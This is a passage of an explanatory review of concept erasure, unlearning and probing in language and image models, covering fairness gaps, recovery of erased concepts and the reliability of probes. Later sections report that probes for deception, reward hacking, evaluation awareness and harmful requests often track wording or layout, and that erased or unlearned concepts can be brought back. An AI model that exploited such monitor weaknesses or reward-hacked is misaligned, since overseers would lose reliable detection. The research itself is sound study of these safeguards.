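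Disease could act as a proxy for race if some diagnoses are more common in one racial group. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) tested this by comparing patients with the same diagnosis, using 13 methods for detecting demographic information in a model's representations. On a large set of chest X-rays, an average of 6.3 of the 13 methods still detected race. Three of the methods flagged everything, and without them the average was 3.3 out of 10. This is moderate evidence that the models encode race for reasons other than disease.

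### When the correlates change

A model trained to detect disease can also learn features that predict the patient's race or age. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, measured this by freezing disease models and training a new final layer to predict a patient's demographic group. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using different settings and several methods for removing demographic shortcuts.

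Models that encoded more demographic information generally had larger gaps in error rates between groups. Among models that judged whether an X-ray was free of disease, the correlation between how well they encoded age and the size of the age gap was 0.82. Among models that detected fluid around the lungs, the same correlation for race was 0.71. This doesn't show that encoding caused the gaps, because a model may encode race without using it. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) points out that researchers have much less direct evidence that models use these attributes than that they encode them.

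Several methods of removing the shortcuts nearly closed the fairness gap on new patients from the Boston data, with little loss of accuracy. But when Yang and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere, the models that had been fairest in Boston were not reliably the fairest. Fairness in Boston correlated negatively with fairness elsewhere in five of 16 combinations of disease task and demographic attribute, and only weakly positively in three more.

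One plausible reason is that correlates change between hospitals. If older patients in Boston usually have their X-rays taken lying down, a model could learn to ignore that clue to age, but another hospital's images may contain different clues. This limits any eraser that a developer fits at only one hospital. The same tests also offer some support for erasure, because the models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new sites. A developer who can't test at every hospital has some reason to choose such a model.

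Training a model on altered copies of each image may also help. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that this technique, called image augmentation, made race harder to detect and improved fairness. Augmentation weakens the proxies without anyone having to identify them.

### Recovery in later layers

An edit to one token's activations may not last, because later layers also read the other tokens. Suppose a developer erases gender from the last token of a résumé at layer 10. The activations for "women's rowing club" still encode gender, and at layer 11 the model can copy it back to the last token. If the edit leaves a nonlinear trace of the concept, a later layer can also make that trace easy to read again.

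*Amnesic Probing* directly tested whether BERT can recover information erased from one of its layers. The researchers used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from one layer's activations, ran the remaining layers as usual, and trained a new probe on each. The later layers recovered most of the information when enough of them remained after the edit. Editing one of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy at later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points, while editing a layer in the second half of the network lowered it by 17 to 46 points.

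The pattern reversed when the researchers hid the word and BERT had to infer it from the rest of the sentence. After they removed part-of-speech information at the second layer, probes on later layers identified parts of speech with only 33% to 42% accuracy. Perhaps the model can recover the part of speech from the word when it has it, but can't easily infer it from context a second time. Gender in a résumé could behave either way, since a first name reveals it directly while a list of hobbies requires some inference.

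Research on self-repair offers less direct evidence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, and found that another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the same effect in individual attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the model's score for the correct next word:

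self-repair = actual change in the score − change expected from losing the head's direct contribution

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score, and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the score rose after they replaced a head's output.

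Much of this may not involve rebuilding anything. Before choosing a word, a language model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the original score is 10, the lost head contributed 0.5, and the division now leaves everything 2% larger:

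change in score = 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31

The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later layer has recovered the head's information. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components add. Self-repair is therefore evidence that removing a component can have a smaller effect than expected, not that a model restores a particular concept such as gender.

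An experiment on merged models offers an analogy. Merging combines two specially trained versions of a model, such as one for code and one for safety, by adding both sets of weight changes to the original. The activations of the merged model differ slightly from what the two changes would produce if their effects simply added up. Zhu (2026), in *READING THE GATE, NOT THE INTERFERENCE*, subtracted this difference at one layer of a 28-layer model and measured how much of it came back by the end:

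| Layer where Zhu removed the difference | Size at the end, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 8 | 99% |
| 14 | 94% |
| 20 | 84% |

The difference came back because the computation that Zhu had not changed produced it again. Zhu concludes that this kind of erasure has to act late, when few layers remain to undo it. But a model may produce the difference between merged models far more automatically than it would infer a concept like gender from a hobby.

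### What a classifier can recover from guarded activations

Even erasing a concept just before the final decision may not stop the model from rebuilding it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, asked whether a linear classifier's decisions could reveal gender when no linear probe can predict gender from the activations. They found that it depends on how many options the classifier has.

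When a linear classifier chooses between two options, such as whether or not to interview an applicant, its decisions don't reveal the applicant's gender if no linear probe with a cut-off can predict gender from the activations. The classifier answers yes when a linear score is above a cut-off, so guessing gender from its answers amounts to using such a probe.

The theorem assumes that the edit protects against probes that use a cut-off, which equal group means don't guarantee. With equal numbers of women and men, the paper's result implies a simple limit:

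gap in interview rates ≤ 2 × (accuracy of the best linear probe − 50%)

In the earlier example of groups with equal averages, the company interviewed 75% of women and 50% of men, a gap of 25 points. The best linear probe identifies gender correctly 62.5% of the time, so the largest possible gap is also 25 points. If the best probe were right only 51% of the time, the gap could be at most 2 points.

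With more options, the protection can fail completely. Suppose a company assigns applicants to four teams based on two activations. Half the women are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the men are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. The classifier computes four linear scores for an applicant at (x, y) and chooses the team with the highest:

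- Team A: x + y
- Team B: −x − y
- Team C: x − y
- Team D: −x + y

Women at (1, 1) score 2, −2, 0 and 0, and go to team A. Women at (−1, −1) go to team B, and the men go to teams C and D. The team therefore reveals every applicant's gender, even though each of the four scores averages 0 for both women and men. This is possible because choosing the highest score is not a linear operation. A yes-or-no rule with a single cut-off can at best separate one of the four points from the rest, so gender guesses based on it would be right at most 75% of the time.

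Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the BERT biographies after erasing gender with R-LACE. When a classifier chose between two professions, its answers revealed little about gender. They then trained classifiers to reveal gender through their choices, and four to eight options were enough to recover gender almost completely. This shows that recovery is possible, but not that an ordinary classifier would do it, because these classifiers weren't predicting professions.

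It still matters for language models, which choose each token from tens of thousands of options. The example shows why erasing a concept just before this choice isn't enough, though some researchers had argued that it was because the final scores are linear. A screener restricted to "yes" and "no" is safer than one that writes a paragraph about each applicant.

### Erased image generators

With image generators, people can see whether an erased concept can return. These models turn random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a text prompt. Developers have tried to erase objects, artists' styles and nudity from them, usually by editing the weights. If an edited model no longer draws a bicycle when someone asks for one, the edit may have removed the concept or only broken the link between the word and the picture.

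Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tried to bring erased concepts back by searching for unusual inputs, giving the model part of a picture to complete, and adding noise while it generated images. Traces of the concepts often returned, and an erasure method that withstood one test could fail another. With an editing method called UCE, a classifier recognised the erased concept in about 4% of images from ordinary prompts, but in 71% after the researchers searched for a better input. Other methods resisted this search much better, though they did more damage to unrelated concepts.

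*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) found that brief retraining could restore erased concepts, much as it restores unlearned facts in language models. In one test, the retraining used a few pictures of the concept, so the model may have partly relearned it. A comparison with a model that had never learned the concept would help distinguish relearning from recovery.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *WHAT REMAINS AFTER CONCEPT ERASURE?*, tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts. They found a pattern of activations linked to each concept in the original model and added it to the edited model as it ran, without changing the prompt or the weights. Objects and nudity often returned, while most artistic styles and copyrighted characters did not. Random patterns of the same size rarely had any effect.

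The added pattern came from the original model and carried information about the concept, so Shi and colleagues can't tell whether the edited model still had the concept or built the pictures from that information. Some pictures showed only a texture or part of the object. In most of these audits, someone outside the model helped bring the concept back. The audits show that erasure often leaves some of a model's ability to draw a concept intact, but they are weaker evidence that the model would recover the concept during ordinary use.

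### Erasing late or at every layer

Supporters of erasure can reply that these results mostly concern a single edit followed by many more layers. If a developer erases the concept again at each layer, each edit can remove what the previous layer rebuilt.

*LEACE* fits an eraser at each layer in turn, with the erasers at earlier layers already switched on. Fitting every eraser to the original model and then switching them all on together may fail. Suppose layer 12 normally stores gender along one direction. After an edit at layer 11, layer 12 may rebuild gender from other clues and store it along a different direction, which an eraser fitted to the original model would miss.

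Their experiments partly support this reply. Removing part-of-speech information from a single layer of BERT had only a mild effect on its predictions until layer 8, and the largest effect was at layer 11 of 12. Editing every layer of larger language models badly damaged their predictions. If the models could easily have rebuilt the information between edits, the damage should have been smaller. But some of the damage may come from losing other information along with the parts of speech.

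The hiring studies suggest the same thing. Karvonen and Marks's edit of every layer transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's edit of a single layer, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

Another weakness of erasing a concept only at a late layer is that earlier layers may already have used it. Suppose layer 10 lowers a woman's suitability score because of her gender. An edit at layer 30 that resets only the gender direction would leave the lower score in place. LEACE at layer 30 would equalize women's and men's average scores, but it would also remove any average difference that came from their qualifications.

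Editing every layer makes it harder for a model to rebuild an erased concept, but doesn't rule it out. A linear edit can leave a nonlinear trace of the concept, which the next layer can make usable before the next edit. The *LEACE* experiments on large language models applied the edits at the start of each layer, so anything the last layer rebuilt could still affect the model's next word. A developer can look for such recovery by training new probes on every layer of the edited model, and by checking whether its decisions still change when only the proxies on a résumé change.

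## What erasure costs in accuracy and unrelated knowledge

Erasing a concept at every layer makes it harder for the model to rebuild, but each additional edit can also damage other information. Some loss is unavoidable because erasure removes information from the activations that may help with the task. The rest comes from methods that remove more than the concept.

### What perfect erasure has to remove

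Suppose a résumé screener's activations take one of eight equally likely values. Four occur only with women's résumés and four only with men's. The activations then hold three bits of information, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one of eight values. One of the three bits is gender, so an eraser that removes gender completely can keep at most two bits.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives the general rule. Let X be the original activations, A the concept and Z the erased activations. If Z carries no information about A, then

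I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

As before, I is shared information and H is uncertainty, both in bits. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the activations that remains once someone knows the applicant's gender. In the example, four equally likely values remain, which is two bits. The proof assumes that the activations determine the concept, and splits what Z reveals about X into two parts:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

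Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second term can't exceed H(X | A). Simai and colleagues' autoencoder has the same limit.

An eraser can reach the limit in this example by pairing each of the women's values with one of the men's and giving both the same code. The four codes hold two bits and are equally common in both groups. This works only if the values can be paired so that each is as common among women as its partner is among men. Suppose instead that women split evenly between two values, while 75% of men have one value and 25% have another. To give both groups an even split of codes, the eraser has to move a randomly chosen third of the men with the common value to the other code. The codes then no longer distinguish those men from the ones who had the rarer value, so the edit also removes information other than gender.

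With partial erasure, the information Z reveals about the concept is at least the information it keeps about X minus H(X | A). In the example, H(X | A) is two bits, so an eraser that keeps 2.5 of the three bits leaks at least half a bit about gender.

A two-valued concept holds at most one bit, a tiny fraction of what thousands of activations can represent, but existing methods often lose much more than that when they erase it. The paper tested several on artificial data, where it could calculate how much other information can be kept while hiding the concept. INLP and LEACE kept most of the information but leaked the concept, while two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the concept but lost much of the rest. The paper's own method reached the calculated limit when the groups had matching distributions. On real word vectors, it leaked less gender information than the other methods but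 kept only about as much other information as the nonlinear ones, perhaps because it had to estimate the distributions from a sample.

### The limit on accuracy

A single bit can still matter a great deal for a particular task. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men should be accepted, and the groups are the same size. A screener whose decisions are independent of gender must accept the same share of each group, for example half. It then wrongly rejects at least 20 of every 100 women and wrongly accepts at least 20 of every 100 men, so its accuracy is at most 80%, even with perfect information about everyone's qualifications.

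Saying yes more or less often doesn't help, because the two error rates must still add up to at least the gap in qualification, as in the earlier hiring example. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this rule from the fact that each group's error rate is at least the gap between the share of yes answers, p, and the share that would be right:

error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ |70% − p| + |p − 30%| ≥ 40%

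When the groups are the same size, the overall error is half of this sum, or at least 20%. A screener that accepts 70% of each group can classify every woman correctly, but it will misclassify 40% of the men. If men were 10% of the applicants, the same screener would be 96% accurate overall and still misclassify 40% of the men.

Allowing a gap in selection rates makes higher accuracy possible. If the company accepts a gap of 10 percentage points, the minimum sum of the two error rates falls to 30%, and the limit on accuracy rises to 85%.

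The limit applies to any model and any method whose answers are fully independent of the group. LEACE equalises the groups' averages but not their whole distributions, so a classifier that uses its output can exceed 80%. Accuracy here also means agreement with the labels, so some of the lost accuracy may be agreement with a company's old prejudices.

### How removal can destroy task features

Methods that rely on probes can do damage beyond what has been proved unavoidable. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a linear probe for a concept may also use task features, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Training tends to favour the probe with the widest margin, which is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. If the task features also separate those nearest examples,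 using them widens the margin.

Suppose the screener has one activation for qualification and one for gender, where positive means a woman. Most résumés have strong gender clues, with readings of 3 or −3. A few have weak clues, with readings of 1 or −1, and in this sample those few come from qualified women and unqualified men. A probe that uses only gender has a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two activations has a margin of about 1.41, so training prefers it. INLP then removes the direction (1, 1):

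| Applicant | Qualification and gender before | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified woman | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Unqualified woman | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Qualified man | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Unqualified man | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Qualified woman, weak clues | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Unqualified man, weak clues | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

Before the edit, a screener that accepted applicants whenever the first number was positive judged everyone correctly without using gender. After the edit, it accepts both men with strong clues and rejects both women, whatever their qualifications. It can't distinguish the last two applicants. A second round of INLP would remove everything that is left.

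Kumar and colleagues found similar damage in real text. They trained classifiers that did not use the concept, then applied INLP without changing the classifiers. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever the concept was correlated with the task. On two collections of tweets, with gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60% under the same conditions.

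Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy drops may leave a classifier that relies on the concept more than before. In an artificial task, Kumar and colleagues had a classifier detect number words while INLP removed sentence length. In one version, by the time accuracy fell, changing the length moved the classifier's output by about 25 percentage points, more than it had moved the original classifier's. Adversarial training also made some classifiers start using the concept.

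These results weaken the case for amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy after erasure as evidence that the model was using the concept. Here accuracy dropped in classifiers that had never used the concept. But the tests put INLP at a disadvantage, because the classifiers couldn't adapt to the edited activations. Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the last step of their classifiers and lost much less accuracy. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing a removal method before relying on it, by applying it to a classifier that ignores the concept and checking whether the classifier still ignores it.

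### Keeping the information the task needs

LEACE also removes information the task needs when the concept and the task are correlated, even though it doesn't train a probe. If most of the qualified applicants in the data are women, the difference between the average activations for men and women reflects qualification as well as gender, so erasing it removes some information about qualification. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* measured this effect on biographies in which 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. After LEACE, the squared size of the covariance between the activations and being a professor fell to 7% of its original value.

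The paper's method, SPLINCE, prevents this by keeping the activations' covariance with the task label unchanged. Of the linear edits that meet both this condition and LEACE's, it is the one that changes the activations least. In the earlier worked example, gender affected only the average of the first activation, and LEACE turned (x₁, x₂) into (x₂/2, x₂). If qualification has a covariance of 0.4 with each activation, LEACE reduces the first covariance to 0.2 and leaves the second at 0.4. SPLINCE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂), which keeps both at 0.4 and still removes the difference between women and men.

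SPLINCE's main limitation is that it doesn't recover any information that LEACE loses. In the example, both edits leave only x₂, and SPLINCE just puts it where an existing classifier reads qualification. A linear classifier retrained on either version can make exactly the same predictions. The paper proves this for any two linear edits that remove the same directions, assuming retraining without regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. With that penalty, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE on the professor task when gender and profession were strongly correlated.

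SPLINCE is most useful when nobody retrains the model, as with a large language model. The paper had three Llama models continue sentences such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". Some professions suggest a gender only by stereotype, while words such as "waitress" state it. The aim was to remove the stereotype and keep the fact. The table shows how many times the odds of "he" over "she" multiply when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one, so 1 means no effect:

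| Model | Stereotype: original, LEACE, SPLINCE | Fact: original, LEACE, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.6, 0.9, 0.8 | 15.7, 12.1, 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 20.2, 16.3, 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 19.0, 7.7, 13.4 |

LEACE and SPLINCE both removed most of the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE recovered about half of the factual effect that LEACE had lost. In the other two models, it made the factual effect much stronger than it was originally, so preserving a covariance did not preserve the models' behaviour. When the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B were edited instead of one, the factual effect rose from 15.7 to 78.2.

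Erasing a concept reduces accuracy only slightly when the concept is loosely related to the task. On the full set of biographies, with 28 professions, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 81.1% with either method. After retraining, no method differed significantly from the others.

### Holes in neighbouring knowledge

In early tests, removing dangerous knowledge from a model's weights seemed to do little damage to its other abilities, since RMU lowered MMLU scores by only a point or two. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for damage that such tests would miss. It defined a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well but the edited model answers badly, even though the answer was not in the material to be forgotten.

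They searched in two ways. For nearby knowledge, they took keywords from the harmful text and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For more distant knowledge, they trained another model to write questions, rewarding it whenever the edited model gave a poor answer to a valid one. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the table shows the share that got a 1, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish:

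| Unlearning method | Nearby questions | Questions found by the search | MMLU before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

LLMU and GAKL train the model to be less likely to produce harmful text, and NPOGD uses harmful answers as examples to avoid. None of the original models' answers to the nearby questions were graded 1. After RMU, the model couldn't give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to other sciences.

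The model edited with RMU failed 74 of the 75 questions from the search (98.7%), but those questions were included because it had already failed them, so the figure doesn't show how often it would fail across all questions. The nearby questions give a fairer estimate because nobody chose them for their difficulty. Almost half of the 105 written for RMU got the lowest grade.

Standard benchmarks miss this damage partly because they spread their questions over many subjects. If 1% of a test covers the damaged area, and accuracy there falls from 60% to 25%, the overall score drops by only 0.35 points. Multiple-choice tests also don't require a model to write anything, so a model that produces gibberish can still pick the right option. In three of the four cases, the training used the TruthfulQA benchmark as the material to protect, and scores on it rose. The damaged areas also differ between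 methods, so no fixed list of questions can cover them all.

Ko and colleagues then tried to repair the model that LLMU had edited. Retraining it on the questions it had failed fixed its answers to the nearby ones, but harmful answers returned, in 10% of cases with one form of retraining and 90% with the other. A new search also found new questions that the model failed. Next, they repeated the unlearning three times, each time adding failed questions to the protected material. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but the share of nearby questions whose answers got the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%.

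The damage depends partly on the method. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested models on ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", which also appeared in the material to be forgotten. With GradDiff, all ten answers were badly degraded. JensUn, which trains the model to refuse, inserted "No" into six of the ten answers. With JensUn++ and PDU, every answer was fluent, although PDU left much of the unwanted knowledge in place. The problem is hardest when harmful and harmless uses overlap. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several recent benchmarks on which standard methods struggled to suppress hazardous answers without harming closely related expertise.

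### Predicting the damage

A developer would like to know about such damage before paying for an unlearning run. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, built 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages on ten topics, had two models unlearn each set with three methods, and measured the effect on every other set. The most aggressive method, gradient ascent, gave these results on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Text | Increase in perplexity | Accuracy on questions about it |
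|---|---|---|
| Passages to be forgotten | 5.0 times | 61.4% → 52.1% |
| Other passages on the same topic | 3.5 times | 57.9% → 54.3% |
| Passages on other topics | 2.3 times | 59.0% → 56.2% |

The damage decreases with distance but doesn't disappear. The other two methods did much less harm, but they also affected the passages to be forgotten less, raising perplexity there by at most 65%.

To predict the harm, Su and colleagues defined a ratio that takes into account how thoroughly the model forgot its target:

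damage ratio = log(increase in perplexity on other text) ÷ log(increase on the forgotten text)

A ratio of 0 means the other text was unaffected, and 1 means it was affected as much as the target. The figures in the table give a ratio of about 0.78 for text on the same topic and 0.52 for text on other topics. The group trained simple statistical models to predict this ratio from features such as the texts' length, vocabulary and similarity. The most useful feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets of text. On a topic left out of training, the best predictor for each combination of model and method explained 58% to 89% of the variation in the ratio.

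Ranking the risks may be more useful than predicting their exact size, because it lets a developer test the riskiest cases first or protect more text on vulnerable topics. The paper reports rank correlations as high as 0.93 between predicted and actual damage, but a separate comparison on Llama gives only 0.54 to 0.59. The predictors also need training on many earlier unlearning runs, and the paper doesn't test RMU. So damage seems partly predictable from the texts alone, but a developer still has to test the edited model.

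### Side effects in image generators

Damage to neighbouring concepts is easier to see in pictures. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects of different sizes, colours and materials. An image classifier checked whether each picture contained what it should:

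| Method | Erased concepts still drawn | Other concepts drawn correctly | Attribute appears on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

Even the gentlest method, UCE, failed on a third of the concepts it should have preserved. The damage was worst for concepts close to the erased one. For example, none of the models shown could draw a blue chair after an edit to erase "blue couch".

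The last column shows a stranger side effect. When a prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, a model with the concept of benches erased drew a wooden bird. The model's attention for the word "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird.

Erasure can cause this damage and still fail to remove the intended concept. For eight of 11 broad categories, such as vehicles, more specific prompts still produced the erased category at least about 80% of the time. Saha and colleagues got better results by erasing the specific versions of an object one after another instead of all at once.

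### Whether capable models lose less

Erasure might do less damage in more capable models. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved more useful information on representations from more capable language models. They attribute this to disentanglement, meaning that these models represent concepts more separately. If gender and profession affect different parts of the activations, an eraser can remove one with less damage to the other. The hiring edits loosely fit this pattern, since the smallest model lost the most on MMLU.

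Other results don't show this trend. ELM lowered the MMLU score of the much larger and more capable Qwen2.5-32B about as much as it lowered the scores of the smaller models. In the professions test, LEACE removed more of the factual effect of gender from Llama 3 8B than from either of the older Llama 2 models. The benefit that Akbari and colleagues found may therefore depend on the method and on what it removes. Greater capability also can't raise the 80% limit on accuracy, which already assumes a screener with perfect information about everyone's qualifications.

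## How far a probe's reading can be trusted

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so it avoids the damage that erasure can do. But a probe that scores well in tests can still mislead when used for monitoring. It may detect a concept that doesn't affect the model's answer, or respond to the wording of a text rather than its meaning.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough weights can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this by training the same probe on meaningless labels and comparing the results.

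They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the comparison, which they call a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random. A word kept its label in every sentence, so "run" might always count as an adjective. ELMo had no reason to represent these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

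selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network probe did almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer made memorising harder and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common safeguard that switches off random units during training, didn't reliably help.

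Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were 5.4 points more selective on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the method because a lookup table that repeats the label it saw for each word in training would do very well on a control task. In real language, a word's label can also depend on its context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is only a rough guide to how much the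 probe contributes.

Control tasks are also hard to adapt to concepts that belong to whole texts, because texts don't recur the way words do. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained their probes for ambition and similar concepts on shuffled labels and tested them on the true ones, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Any probe would do the same, however much it had memorised, because shuffled labels contain no information about the true ones. Their probes still worked with very few weights, which is better evidence against memorisation.

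### Erasing a concept to see whether the model uses it

Even a selective probe can't show that the model uses the concept. To test for use, *Amnesic Probing* erased six linguistic properties, one at a time, from BERT's final activations and checked whether its predictions changed. BERT had to predict words that it could see in the input, and did so correctly about 94% of the time before any edit. The table shows four of the properties:

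| Erased property | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

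A probe could easily read where phrases begin, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasing a property harmed predictions. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.5 points.

The last column shows a control in which random directions were removed, because removing many directions harms the model regardless of what they contain. For parts of speech, random removal did little harm, so most of the damage came from the particular directions erased. For grammatical relations, the edit removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal was nearly as destructive. In a second control, the researchers gave BERT the erased labels back and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only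 to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which means the edit for grammatical relations had removed other information too.

These experiments used INLP, and *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test with a smaller edit. With 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a layer. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, nearly half the total, and a probe could still beat the majority baseline. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses the information, with INLP having its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Because INLP removed so many dimensions, nobody can tell how much of its effect came from losing parts of speech. Kumar and colleagues also found that INLP can harm classifiers that never used the concept, which is another reason to prefer the LEACE result. Choosing layers by probe accuracy would have given the wrong ones as well, since probes read parts of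 speech best at earlier layers.

People who prefer monitoring can use erasure to test their probes, even if they never deploy an edited model. A company with a probe for reward hacking, for example, can erase the probe's concept during a trial and count how often the model cheats. If cheating falls, and removing random directions has no such effect, the model was probably using what the probe reads. If the amount of cheating doesn't change, the probe may be reading a by-product, or the model may hold a second copy of the concept.

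Information that a model encodes but doesn't use can still be a useful warning if it reliably accompanies the behaviour being monitored. But a fairness audit has to establish whether the model uses the information, because a résumé screener that encodes gender without using it isn't discriminating.

Steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, also tests whether the model uses that direction. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared two directions for deception in Llama-3.1-8B, one from a trained linear probe and one from the difference between average activations on deceptive and honest transcripts. The probe detected deception best on new data. They then added each direction, at the same strength, while the model read honest transcripts, and asked it whether the assistant was being deceptive.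 The probe's direction moved the answer by only 13% of the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, while the difference in averages moved it by 153%. On new scenarios, neither direction had much effect on how deceptively the model itself wrote. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief, the trained direction was not the best detector, and a related direction steered best. A probe can therefore detect a behaviour well without finding the direction that most affects the model.

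### What a probe has learned to read

Training rewards a probe for using anything that separates the two sets of examples, whether or not it is the intended concept. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that are supposed to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in layout. Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and took conversational prompts from a test set. The table shows the share of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests:

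| Prompts | Usual training | Training on both layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout. Training on both layouts fixed the errors in the table, but the new probe may not detect testing either. All the conversational test prompts came from one dataset, so the new probe could have learned that dataset's style. When Devbunova gave both probes 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks, they classified every one as ordinary use.

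Probes for harmful requests can make similar mistakes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that such probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was usually above 95%. The researchers then made harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these as harmful, so their accuracy was only 8% to 37%. Rewording the same harmless questions raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

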